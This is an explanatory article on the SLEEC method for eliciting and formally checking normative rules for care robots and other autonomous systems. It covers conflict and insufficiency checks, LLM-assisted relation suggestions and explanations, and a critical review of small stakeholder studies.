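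Short names are useful because a specification has to leave some things out, as the language's designers could point out. A carer would stop reading a rule about opening windows if it described the motor. However, a short name works only when people already agree on what it covers. Two people watching the robot would probably agree on whether it had opened a window, but they could easily disagree on whether it had interfered "safely" with someone's cooking.

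A team can check every event and measure by asking whether two observers might disagree about it. If they might, the stakeholders should write down what counts, with one example that does and one that doesn't. They can then break the event into more concrete ones, as the file does for FireSafetyMeasures. For ConsiderUserPractices, the first step might be to ask the user which foods they avoid and have the robot check each dish against that list before suggesting it.

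## Checking the rule set and returning it to the stakeholders

Rules that are sensible individually can cause trouble in combination. A home-care robot should presumably not call an ambulance for someone who refuses one, and it should call the emergency services when the smoke alarm sounds. But a person who has fallen may refuse an ambulance just before a burning pan sets off the alarm. A group reading through its rules in a meeting can easily miss cases like this, so researchers at York and Toronto use software to search for them. The software shows which rules cause the problem and in what circumstances, and the stakeholders decide what to change.

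### Five kinds of well-formedness issue

Feng and colleagues define five faults that a rule set can have, which they call well-formedness issues. The table illustrates them with rules for the dressing robot, adapted from their examples.

| Issue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule applies, the robot must break some rule | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, but must not open them for 40 minutes after any request |
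| Situational conflict | The robot can usually obey the rule, but earlier events can make this impossible | The robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling support, but must keep them closed for 30 minutes after it starts dressing the user |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but other rules already make it signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of signalling |
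| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do what a concern describes | The robot must open the curtains for a dressed user, but no rule forbids it to open them for an undressed one |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules leave no way to achieve a purpose | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it cannot stay with the user for 30 minutes |

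The situational conflict depends on timing. Suppose the robot calls support at noon and must therefore open the curtains by 12:40. If it starts dressing the user at 12:05, it must keep them closed until 12:35, which leaves five minutes to open them. If it starts at 12:10 with the curtains still closed, it has no time left to open them. A vacuous conflict doesn't depend on timing, because every request from a dressed user causes it.

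Feng and colleagues state the definitions exactly by comparing sets of traces, or possible courses of events. Write L(Rules) for the traces that obey every rule, L(c) for those in which concern *c* comes true, and L(p) for those that achieve purpose *p*. Then:

- rule *r* is redundant if L(Rules without r) ⊆ L(Rules);
- the rules are insufficient against *c* if L(Rules) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅;
- the rules are over-restrictive for *p* if L(Rules) ∩ L(p) = ∅.

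Redundancy is the least serious of these faults, and a team may keep a redundant rule deliberately, perhaps because a regulator will look for it. But somebody may later change one version of the requirement and forget the other.

### Why concerns and purposes need their own elicitation

Software can find conflicts and redundancies by comparing the rules with one another. It cannot find insufficiency or over-restrictiveness this way, because the rules don't specify what they should prevent or what they must leave possible. They specify only what the robot must do when something happens, so a robot that is never used obeys all of them. Feng and colleagues therefore extended the language with a construct that begins with "exists" and requires an event to occur. For example, one purpose in the ALMI home-care robot's file is that a call to the emergency services can occur when a person is on the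 floor.

Concerns and purposes have the same form, and only people can tell them apart. Feng and colleagues use the statement that a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains as a privacy concern in one example and as desirable behaviour in another.

Stakeholders gain little by copying concerns from the rules. In the ALMI file, they copied nine of the 11 concerns this way. The check raised only the other two, one of which exposed a gap.

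A weak purpose is just as uninformative, because the rules pass the test for a purpose if a single trace achieves it. They pass for "the robot can inform the user" unless they silence the robot completely. They pass for the purpose about emergency calls if the robot can call for someone who agrees, even if it cannot call for someone who is unconscious. Stakeholders should therefore write purposes for the difficult cases, such as "the robot can get help within four minutes for a person who does not respond".

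### Comparing the rules two at a time

The York group's toolkit, SLEEC-TK, compares rules in pairs. It uses York's tock-CSP definition of the rules, and the check has four steps.

1. The toolkit translates each rule into a tock-CSP process.
2. It runs two of them side by side. An event that both rules mention, such as an emergency call, can happen only when both processes allow it.
3. A program called FDR, a *model checker*, explores the possible sequences of events and readings. If one rule's deadline arrives while the other rule still forbids the response, the processes cannot continue. This *deadlock* reveals a conflict.
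4. To find redundancy, the checker tests whether obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

When the checker finds a conflict, it returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of events that leads to the conflict. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* gives an example in which one rule requires an emergency call within two minutes of a fall and another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The counterexample lists the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a row of "tocks" for the passing time. A lawyer would have to work out from this list that the robot is stuck because it is required to make a call that it is forbidden to make. The counterexample is also harder to follow because the names of the levels begin with E there but with L in the rules.

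Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP partly because engineers can use the same notation to check a robot's design against the finished rules. They say they could have used first-order logic to check the rules for consistency, but not to check the design later with a model checker.

The main weakness of the pairwise method is that it misses faults involving more than two rules. In the redundancy example above, the rule about signalling and the rule about opening the curtains after a signal make the 30-minute rule redundant only in combination. Some of the conflicts that Feng and colleagues found in real rule sets also involved three rules. Checking larger groups one by one soon becomes laborious. ALMI's 33 rules, for example, form 528 pairs but 5,456 groups of three. The pairwise method also does not use concerns or purposes, so it cannot find insufficiency or over-restrictiveness.

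### Checking all the rules together

Feng and colleagues' method, N-Check, considers the whole set. The tool that implements it is called LEGOS-SLEEC. It turns each rule into a logical formula about events and their times. For the 30-minute curtain rule, the formula says that for every request *r* from a dressed user there is an opening *o* such that

time(r) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(r) + 30.

The tool then adds a statement, which depends on the fault, and searches for a trace that makes both the rules and the statement true. This is called a *satisfiability* test.

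| To find | Rules the tool keeps | Statement it adds | Result that shows a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All | This rule applies at some point | No such trace exists |
| Redundancy | All except the rule in question | The robot breaks that rule | No such trace exists |
| Insufficiency | All | The concern comes true | A trace exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | All | The robot achieves the purpose | No such trace exists |

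For the vacuous conflict about the curtains, the tool adds that a dressed user asks for them to be opened at minute 0. One rule then requires an opening between minutes 0 and 30, and the other forbids one between minutes 0 and 40. No trace can satisfy both rules, so the tool reports the conflict.

Situational conflicts are harder to find because the tool must find a history after which every possible future breaks a rule. As a shortcut, Feng and colleagues look for a moment when a rule applies but other duties already block the response it requires, as when a ban covers all the time that remains before a deadline. Every conflict this test finds is real under their definitions, but it misses some.

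The conflicts it misses arise from something the robot will have to do later. Feng and colleagues describe the pattern with abstract events, but it could occur with four rules for a dressing robot:

- When the user asks for daylight, open the curtains within five minutes.
- When the user asks for daylight, do not start on a garment for one minute.
- When the user asks for help with a garment, start on it within three minutes.
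- After starting on a garment, keep the curtains closed for four minutes.

Suppose the robot started on a shirt a minute ago, and the user now asks for both daylight and a jumper. The robot must open the curtains by minute 5, but the shirt keeps them closed until minute 3. The robot must also start on the jumper after minute 1 and by minute 3, which keeps the curtains closed until after minute 5. It therefore cannot obey all four rules. The shortcut does not detect this conflict because, when the user asks, no ban blocks the curtains for the whole time allowed.

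The tool explains a fault in one of two ways. If it finds a trace that realises a concern, it shows the trace as an example of what could go wrong. If it proves that no such trace exists, it highlights the parts of the rules that the proof uses. Suppose "open the curtains within 20 minutes of a request in daytime" is redundant because another rule requires the robot to open them within 10 minutes of any request. The tool highlights the request, the opening and the time limits, but not "in daytime", which makes no difference to the redundancy. For a situational conflict, it shows the circumstances and the clashing clauses.

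Early versions also listed the value of every measure at every moment. After stakeholders complained, Kolyakov and colleagues kept only the measures that appear in the triggers or exceptions of the clashing rules. For a concern, the newer version also lists the existing rules that mention the same events, so people can see whether to tighten one of them or write a new one.

The order of repairs matters because a conflict can hide other faults. If two rules clash whenever a user falls, no trace that obeys both can contain a fall. A check for the concern "the robot leaves a fallen user alone" will then find nothing, although nobody has dealt with it. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* therefore recommends resolving vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancy last. Stakeholders should run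 the checks again after each repair.

### A refusal followed by a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues apply the pairwise method to two ALMI rules. One requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The other requires a call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but forbids the call for four minutes if the person does not assent.

Suppose the robot finds the person at minute 0 and the person refuses help. The ban on calling lasts until minute 4. An alarm at minute 1 requires a call by minute 3, and an alarm at minute 2 requires one by minute 4, so the ban prevents both calls. An alarm at minute 3 gives the robot until minute 5, so it can call during the last minute. The robot therefore cannot make the required call for any alarm that sounds up to two minutes after the fall.

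The article's explanation doesn't match its rules. It says the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, and it describes the ban as lasting three minutes, but a three-minute ban would cause the conflict only if the alarm sounded in the first minute. The difference hardly affects the argument, but it shows how easily people misstate time limits, even in a set of three rules.

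Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. The table shows when the robot may answer the alarm before and after this repair.

| Alarm sounds | Call due by | With the four-minute ban | With the one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ minutes before the fall, no call yet | Minute ½ | Cannot call in time | Cannot call in time |
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | Cannot call in time | After minute 1 |
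| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Cannot call in time | After minute 1 |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | Cannot call in time | At once |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | After minute 4 | At once |

As the first row shows, the repair leaves one case unresolved. If the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called, its deadline for calling comes during the new ban. The robot can avoid this by calling as soon as it hears the alarm, but the rules allow it to wait.

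Shortening the ban also weakens every refusal, even when there is no fire. If a person slips, feels fine and says "don't call anyone", the robot may now call anyway after one minute. The checks would not report this, because a shorter ban causes no conflict and the ALMI file contains no concern about calling against someone's wishes. If stakeholders added such a concern, for example that the robot calls an ambulance five minutes after a person refuses one, the whole-set check would show that even the original ban was too short to prevent it.

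It would seem more natural to let a fire override the refusal, since someone who declines help with a bruised hip has not declined help in a fire. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how engineers might build the robot, but not in their revised rules. The language makes this awkward to include because the robot reads its measures when it finds the person. An exception for an active alarm would cover one that was already sounding, but would not lift the ban if the alarm sounded later. Together with the one-minute ban, this exception would remove the remaining conflict.

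The team should put the case to the stakeholders before proposing any numbers. It could ask, "Someone has fallen and refused an ambulance, and now the smoke alarm goes off. What should the robot do?" Most people would probably say it should call the fire brigade, and few would suggest that refusals should expire after a minute.

### A person who cannot answer

Calinescu and colleagues use the whole-set check to examine what happens when the person on the floor is unconscious. Such a person cannot assent, so the original rule forbids the robot to call for help. The rule set is over-restrictive because this defeats the purpose of keeping the user safe. They add a measure called userResponsive and narrow the exception so that only a responsive person who doesn't assent can delay the call, and only for one minute. If the person is unresponsive, the robot must call within four minutes, so it must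 be able to detect whether a person is responsive.

Calinescu and colleagues say that under the original rule the robot could never call for help when a person is unresponsive. Read strictly, the rule allows the call after a four-minute ban, so their claim is true only for those four minutes.

The example may also give the software too much credit. The original rules had no measure that distinguished silence from refusal, so nobody could use their terms to state the purpose "the robot can call for an unresponsive person". Somebody had to think of the unconscious person before that purpose could be written and checked. Feng and colleagues found no over-restrictiveness when they checked the full ALMI rule set, which contains the same exception. The purposes in that file require only that a call be possible after a fall, and a call is possible if the person agrees.

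### The corrections in the published ALMI file

The Normative Requirements Repository publishes the ALMI rules with the corrections that stakeholders made after Feng and colleagues' check. It records three changes.

The stakeholders corrected an insufficiency in the smoke-alarm rule. One concern was that the robot might not call the emergency services within two minutes of an alarm, but the rule allowed five, so a robot that called after four minutes would have obeyed the rule and still been too late. They added a rule with a two-minute deadline and left the five-minute rule in place. The older rule is now redundant, since any call within two minutes is also within five. If someone later relaxes the two-minute rule to ten minutes and forgets the older one, the robot will still have to call within five.

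To resolve a situational conflict, they added an event called AskCallHelp and replaced the rule about falls with three others:

- When a person is on the floor, ask whether to call for help.
- If the person does not assent, do not call the emergency services.
- If the person does not assent, do not inform the caregiver.

The new event separates finding a person from asking them, which the original rule did not do. But as published, none of the three corrected rules requires the robot to call an ambulance when an injured person says they want one. The deleted rule required this, and no other rule in the file requires an emergency call after a fall.

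The ban on informing the caregiver can also create a new conflict with another ALMI rule, which requires the robot to inform the caregiver as part of its fire-safety response. If that response begins just as a person on the floor declines help, the robot must both inform the caregiver and not inform them. Running the check again should find this conflict.

The stakeholders also withdrew a concern as *spurious*, meaning that the behaviour it described was not a problem. The concern was that the robot might not call the emergency services when a person was on the floor, the user was occupied and the risk was high. The original rules allowed this if the person refused help, which the stakeholders presumably found acceptable. Feng and colleagues attribute spurious concerns to overly general wording.

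However, this was the only concern in the file about failing to call after a fall. If the stakeholders had narrowed it to people who assent, the original rule would have satisfied the narrower concern and the corrected rules would not have, so the check would have exposed the missing duty to call. Before discarding a concern, a team should therefore try adding a condition to it, and keep the narrower version if anyone still finds it worrying.

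### Using language models to supply unstated relations

Both checking methods treat the names of events and measures as arbitrary labels. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives the example of two rules for when the battery is low, one requiring the system to mute its notifications and the other requiring it to warn the user. A muted system can't deliver the warning, but the software treats muting and warning as unrelated events and reports no conflict.

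An expert could write down all such relations by hand, but this takes a great deal of time. The method in the paper, called RAINCOAT, has a language model suggest them instead. It covers several kinds of relation:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| One event includes another | Drinking water is drinking a liquid |
| Two events cannot happen at once | Opening and closing the same door |
| One event must come before another | Closing a door before locking it |
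| One measure implies another | If a door is open, it is not locked |
| Two measures mean the same | "The patient has consented" and "the user has consented", if all users are patients |

The researchers gave GPT-4 the names of the events and measures, a definition and example of each relation, and a format for its answers. They asked it to justify each answer before giving a verdict, which seemed to reduce made-up justifications for random verdicts. They also asked for confidence scores, but these were artificial and varied between attempts.

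A filter then checks the answers for contradictions. For example, the model's answers might include the claims that one event includes another and that the first always happens before the second. An event cannot both coincide with another and precede it, so the filter removes the claim of inclusion. When accepted relations together imply a new one, the filter queries the model to confirm it. Finally, stakeholders review the remaining suggestions, and those they approve become part of the whole-set check.

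The filter can remove contradictions but cannot detect false relations that cause none, so human review is essential. In the researchers' tests, stakeholders rejected nearly half of the suggestions. Later models might do better, but they would still lack information about how a particular home or clinic works.

Even a correct relation may capture only part of what people mean. In the low-battery example, the relation rules out muting notifications and sending a warning at the same instant. Stakeholders could pass the software's check by letting the system send the warning one second later, although notifications would still be muted. To prevent this, they would need to specify that muting lasts until somebody turns notifications back on. The extended language can express this with one event that starts a state and another that ends it, but people have to define such relations themselves.

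### Using language models to explain conflicts

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* presents SLEEC-LLM, a program that uses a language model after the pairwise check has found a fault. The program sends the model the counterexample, the rules, their formal meaning and a plain-language description of the system. For the conflict about falls and low emergency levels, the reply should name the two rules, describe a scenario in which they clash, classify the error, and suggest two repairs with reasons. The stakeholders then edit the rules and run the checker again.

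This division of labour catches some of the model's mistakes. The checker will report a suggested repair that leaves the conflict in place, and it may be unable to read one that is badly written. Participants in a small trial had some trouble with the syntax. But nothing checks the explanation, and a repair can remove a conflict by removing a protection. For example, deleting either the rule against unnecessary emergency calls or the duty to call after a fall would pass the check.

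Stakeholders should therefore discuss the scenario before they look at the suggested repairs. Once they have agreed on what the robot should do, they can reject any repair that would make it do something else, even if the checker accepts it.

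## What studies with stakeholders have shown

Trials of the SLEEC process have mostly tested its software. Researchers have counted the faults the software finds in a rule set and watched lawyers, ethicists and psychologists try to repair them. They have studied elicitation much less.

### Nine rule sets

In the largest study, Feng and colleagues tested their check of the whole rule set on nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small mixed teams, then met to review them by hand. After this review, the tool's developers ran the check in one session per system and asked each team which of the reported issues were real.

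| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Purposes blocked | Real insufficiencies | Spurious concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI (home-care robot) | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ASPEN (forest drone) | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoCar (self-driving car) | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BSN (wearable health sensors) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DressAssist (dressing robot) | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
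| CSI-Cobot (factory robot) | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| DAISY (emergency-department triage) | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DPA (data-processing agreements) | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD (driver attentiveness) | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The real issues in this table total 68, but the article's abstract gives 62 and its list of repairs gives 63. The list has 11 issues for the car instead of 15, and one for the dressing robot instead of two. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

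The check found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had already removed them in their review. It did find 20 situational conflicts that remained after that review. Each involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the system's measures, so people could easily miss it. The participants said they would rather have skipped the meeting and gone straight to the tool, which would have saved them at least ten hours. But a team that skips the meeting loses a chance to discuss whether the rules are the right ones, which the tool cannot check.

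More than half of the real issues were insufficiencies, which a team can find only if it has written suitable concerns. The car's team wrote 12 concerns, and the check raised nine of them. ALMI's team copied most of its concerns from its own rules, and the check raised two. The table therefore doesn't show that ALMI's rules were better than the car's.

All six spurious results were also concerns. The participants debated some concerns at length, such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. A doctor might want to prevent patients from doing this, while a privacy lawyer might want to guarantee that they can. Calling such a concern spurious is an ethical decision, so the number of spurious concerns only partly measures the tool's accuracy.

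The software took less than 50 seconds per system on an ordinary laptop. Developing, collecting and evaluating the nine case studies took people about 140 hours, so a faster checker would hardly reduce the total time.

The eight participants were all co-authors of the article. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the tool, which reduces the risk that anyone wrote rules to suit the check. But because the participants were going to publish the results, they may still have tried harder than usual to understand the tool's output. This matters little for the number of conflicts, which the software can demonstrate, but it matters a lot for the finding that non-technical people considered the explanations clear and helpful.

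### What the teams changed

Feng and colleagues recorded the changes each team made to resolve its issues.

| System | Events or measures added | Rules added | Rules refined | Rules merged | Rules deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ASPEN | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| AutoCar | 1 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BSN | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DressAssist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CSI-Cobot | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
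| DAISY | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DPA | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| SafeSCAD | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 52 | 20 | 6 | 9 |

About 60 per cent of the changes to rules were additions. The teams also left one SafeSCAD issue unresolved because it was too complex.

Seven of the nine teams needed at least one new event or measure. The 15 additions are few compared with the 533 events and measures that the teams had already declared, but they include only those made during the check. A team that noticed a missing capability while writing its first rules would already have declared it. The article does not count new events and new measures separately, but all five additions in the published files for ALMI, the car and the factory robot are events.

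### The self-driving car

According to the Normative Requirements Repository, its *AutoCar* rules come from one technical and one non-technical participant, who based them on use cases in a software requirements report for a project to help self-driving cars recognise emergency vehicles. Many of the rules therefore cover ordinary driving functions, such as staying centred in the lane or displaying the route.

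Twelve of the car's 20 new rules concern the same privacy problem. An original rule forbade the car to record people without their consent when its system became ready. The check showed that the car could still record them when it changed speed, so the team repeated the ban for 12 events, including slowing down, changing lanes and turning on the sensors. Stopping is not one of these events, so the rules still allow the car to film people at a crossing without their consent. The bans also have no time limit, so under Feng and colleagues' definition each lasts only an instant. A single rule to stop and delete any recording made without consent would have covered every situation, although it would have needed new events.

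Two of the 12 rules are themselves redundant. One repeats the original ban, and another repeats a rule the team had added to resolve an earlier concern. Since these 12 rules make up nearly a quarter of all the rules added in the study, the total is a poor measure of how many separate omissions the teams found.

Another repair left a gap in passenger safety. The original rule showed an alert only if the door was open, the seat belt was unfastened and there was no destination, all at once. The team wrote a concern about the car driving off when any one of these was true and the user had not yet said yes to driving, then added a rule with the same condition. If the user says yes with the door open, nothing in the corrected rules prevents the car from setting off. The check cannot detect this because the concern, like the rule, applies only before the user says yes.

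The repairs also caused conflicts. According to the notes in the file, three of the four repairs for situational conflicts changed rules that the team had added earlier in the check. For example, the team first added a rule forbidding the car to drive after displaying an error. When this rule conflicted with others, the team replaced it with a new event, StopAutonomousAssistance. An error can occur in the middle of a journey, and the file does not specify who controls the car after the assistance stops.

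### The factory robot

*CSI Cobot*, in the Normative Requirements Repository, covers a robot that works beside people in a factory. One technical and two non-technical participants wrote the robot's rules. A check of the rules found six insufficiencies and no conflicts, and fixing the insufficiencies changed what the robot has to detect.

One of the original rules required the moving robot to "account for human randomness", which gives an engineer little to implement. During the check, the team added an event for a person acting unpredictably and wrote rules for it. The robot must stop, ask permission, and move away from the person if a route is available. Another rule forbids it to move when it asks permission. The team thus replaced a vague duty with an event the robot must detect and specific rules for responding to it, which is much closer to the aim of elicitation than the car's 12 bans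 are.

However, these rules require the robot to stay still and move away at the same time. The software does not detect the conflict because it treats RobotMoving and MoveAwayFromHuman as unrelated names. The team still has to decide which is safer when somebody stumbles towards the robot.

One of the three new events, Communicate, may not be a new capability. The robot had to inform people whenever it was being prepared for work, so a second rule to inform them if they were present was redundant. The team changed the second rule's response from InformHuman to Communicate. The software no longer flags the rule as redundant, but nothing in the file explains how communicating with people differs from informing them. The 15 added events and measures are therefore not a reliable count of missing capabilities.

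### Relations proposed by GPT-4

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* reports how well GPT-4 suggested relations between events or measures for the same nine rule sets. Two to four of the non-technical participants labelled each system's relations individually, and the researchers accepted a relation if a majority thought it correct.

GPT-4 proposed 103 relations, and the participants accepted 53. Acceptance ranged from 15 of 20 relations for the triage system to one of nine for the driver-attentiveness system. The accepted relations included 27 pairs of events that cannot happen together and 13 pairs of measures that cannot both be true. Participants took between four and 30 minutes to review each system's relations.

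When the researchers repeated the check with the accepted relations, they found 13 new issues, all of which the participants considered relevant. Six were vacuous conflicts, a fault the original check had not found in any of the nine rule sets, and seven were redundancies. The triage system had nine of the new issues, and six of the nine systems had none.

The paper's example of a vacuous conflict shows how minor such a fault can be. One rule requires the triage robot to examine a patient's state when it meets them, but gives no deadline. Under the Toronto definition, the robot must then meet and examine the patient at the same instant. It cannot obey the rule if, as GPT-4 suggested, the two events cannot coincide. The suggested repair is to add a ten-minute deadline. The fault is worth fixing, but the repair doesn't require anyone to choose between two values.

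The study counted false suggestions but did not look for relations that GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4 proposed no relations for the dressing robot, which has more events and measures than any other system in the study. It probably missed at least one, because the robot can open and close curtains, and those two actions seem related. The study used a model available in 2024, and newer models may miss fewer relations and suggest fewer false ones.

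### Two pairs and two systems

The same paper includes the only experiment in which different people wrote rules for the same system. There were two pairs, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a doctor. The systems were Tabiat, a phone application that reports the symptoms of patients with chronic lung disease to their doctors, and Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia at home. Each pair received a detailed description of the system's capabilities and surroundings.

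| System | Pair | Method | Rules | Events | Measures | Conflicts left | Redundancies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabiat | Philosopher and psychologist | No guidance, checked by hand | 19 | 27 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Tabiat | Lawyer and doctor | Guided, checked by software | 28 | 37 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Casper | Lawyer and doctor | Guided, checked by hand | 57 | 59 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Casper | Philosopher and psychologist | Guided, checked by software | 26 | 38 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

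The researchers conclude that guidance makes a rule set more comprehensive. They compare the 19 unguided rules for Tabiat with the 57 guided ones for Casper, and observe that the unguided pair considered only some of the system's capabilities. But the two rule sets were also written by different people for different systems. For Tabiat alone, the guided pair wrote 28 rules and the unguided pair 19, a much smaller difference that could easily be due to who wrote them. For Casper, both pairs had guidance, yet one wrote more than twice as many rules as the other.

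The zero fault counts for the software-checked rule sets were also to be expected, because the pairs repaired faults until the software reported no more, and the researchers then used the same software to count those that remained. The result shows that people without technical training can complete the repairs, usually within three rounds, but not that their rules would treat a person with dementia better. The process took at least twice as long as guided writing with a manual check, but participants who had checked concerns and purposes were more confident that they had written enough rules, and regretted not having checked them for the other system.

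The participants in this experiment were also co-authors. They were less convinced by GPT-4's suggestions here than in the first part of the study, rejecting 81 of 145.

The researchers did not compare what the rules required, so the experiment does not show whether two groups given the same system write the same rules. To avoid bias from the participants' different professions, they considered only the size of each rule set and its formal faults. The 57 and 26 rules for Casper might impose similar duties, with one pair dividing them more finely, or they might differ on when the robot may override a confused person. That difference would matter much more to someone who has to live with the robot than the number of redundancies.

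### Trials of better explanations

Kolyakov and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which eight people wrote 233 rules and found 40 issues. The number of issues differs from that in the 2024 study of nine systems, but the number of rules and most of the participants' professions match, so the two studies probably share most of their material and their results should not be added together. The preliminary study was mainly used to collect the complaints that led to the tool's redesign.

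They then tested the new version with a psychologist, a doctor, a software engineer and a philosopher. Each person resolved one situational conflict and one insufficiency with the old explanations, and one of each with the new explanations on different systems. The article does not state the unit of time, presumably minutes.

| Participant | Conflict, old version | Conflict, new version | Insufficiency, old version | Insufficiency, new version |
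|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 | 6.46 | 2.45 |
| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 | 3.30 | 1.29 |
| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 | 4.26 | 3.10 |

Everyone was faster with the new version. Two people used the old version on the systems where the other two used the new one, so easier systems alone cannot explain the result. But the differences between people were as large as those between versions. On the same ALMI conflict, the doctor was faster with the old version than the engineer and the philosopher were with the new one. Some of the improvement also came from automatic completion of names, which speeds up typing but doesn't make a conflict clearer.

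The new version's list of related rules helped when it was short, as with the three rules for the health sensors. The list for the forest drone had nine rules, and reading it was not much better than reading the whole file.

These four participants are thanked in the article but did not write it. They may not have been newcomers, since a philosopher, a psychologist and a doctor had also taken part in the 2024 experiment with Tabiat and Casper.

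The study in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* tested SLEEC-LLM's explanations and suggested repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had to repair rule sets in which the researchers had planted four faults. One group worked on ALMI with the language model and then on the forest drone without it, and the other group did the reverse. Each group had 25 minutes per task.

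With the language model, both groups repaired all four faults, in 12½ minutes for ALMI and the full 25 minutes for the drone. Without it, both ran out of time after repairing two. The researchers calculate that the average time to fix a fault fell by 63 per cent. Both groups used the language model first, so practice should have helped them in the manual task, which makes the result more convincing. However, tiredness could have hindered them.

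Each combination of system and method had only one group, so a single quick or confident participant could account for much of the difference. The paper doesn't state how many people took part or whether any had worked on the tool. It also counts a fault as repaired when the checker stops reporting it, even if the repair removed a protection.

### Ordinary workshops and end users

None of these studies compared the process with an ordinary workshop, in which a facilitator helps people discuss a system and write down requirements in prose. The closest comparison is the pair of experts who worked without guidance, but they are a weak substitute for a well-run workshop. Feng and colleagues leave a controlled study to future work. Without one, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the SLEEC method and how much comes from several people spending hours thinking about one robot.

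All the participants were professionals. No study lists a participant as a person needing help to dress, a family carer, a factory worker or a patient. The doctor probably had the most experience of the people such systems serve. The studies therefore support the claim that lawyers and philosophers can use the notation, but both groups read difficult documents for a living. A care-home resident might be unable to follow even the improved explanations, but might also notice at once that a rule about being dressed is wrong.

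The trials also draw on few examples and few institutions. ALMI and the forest drone appear in all four publications, and the researchers come from the two universities that developed the methods. The University of Toronto publishes each rule set before and after its corrections, which would help an independent team run a better trial. That team could give several new groups the same description of one robot, with some groups using the SLEEC process and others attending an ordinary workshop of the same length. Users and carers who had not helped write the rules could then judge what each rule set would make the robot do in a dozen everyday situations.

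## When the system lacks what a rule needs, and building the rules into it

Stakeholders may agree on a rule that the robot cannot follow. The curtain rule depends on whether the user is undressed, but none of the dressing robot's listed components detects this. The team can add the capability, rewrite the rule, remove the function that made the rule necessary, or stop the project.

| Choice | What the team could do about the curtains | Drawback |
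|---|---|---|
| Add | Train the camera software to recognise when the user is undressed | The robot has to analyse pictures of the user undressed |
| Rewrite | Keep the curtains closed while the robot is dressing the user | The rule no longer protects someone who undresses without the robot |
| Remove | Take away the robot's control over the curtains | A user who cannot reach the curtains must wait for another person |
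| Stop | Abandon the robot | The user gets no help from it at all |

If the rule were rewritten to use the robot's existing dressing signals, the robot could open the curtains while someone is half dressed. In the design that Getir Yaman and colleagues modelled in 2025, the software signals when dressing starts and when it is complete, but it also sends the completion signal when the user abandons dressing halfway.

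When a system lacks something a rule needs, Calinescu and colleagues expect the team to return to its list of capabilities, add what the rules need and remove what causes too many problems. A new sensor can make further norms relevant, so it helps to check first whether the robot already has the information. Removing a function can also cause problems. If the team removes the emergency call but keeps the fall detector, the robot will detect a person on the floor and do nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a duty of care.

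### Missing capabilities that nobody notices

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts, with backgrounds including ethics, law, psychology and engineering, to write rules for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot. They encouraged the experts to imagine capabilities that later versions might have. Eight of the 14 rules for the dressing robot needed an imagined capability. One of these requires the robot to provide information on request, and to refer the user to a human carer if the information is unavailable or confidential.

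The effect of a missing capability depends on where the rule uses it:

- If the robot cannot detect the trigger, the rule never applies, so the robot never breaks it.
- If the robot cannot perform the response, it breaks the rule whenever that response is due.
- If the robot cannot obtain a measure, an engineer has to choose a default value, and the robot acts as if that value were always correct.

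A trigger that the system cannot detect is the easiest gap to overlook, because the rule is never activated and so is never violated. This happens, for example, when a robot has a rule about answering requests for information but cannot recognise such a request.

Getir Yaman and colleagues check a design only against rules whose events it supports. After the experts repaired the dressing robot's rules, 16 remained. The researchers checked the design against five, and it satisfied four. A manager told only that the design satisfied four out of five rules might think the robot was nearly ready, although nobody had checked it against the other 11. A team should list the unchecked rules and decide for each whether to add, rewrite, remove or stop.

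### Stopping as a success

A team using Calinescu and colleagues' process may cancel a project because of lasting disagreement, because a necessary capability is impossible or too expensive, or because the system is no longer useful after the team has removed its most troublesome functions.

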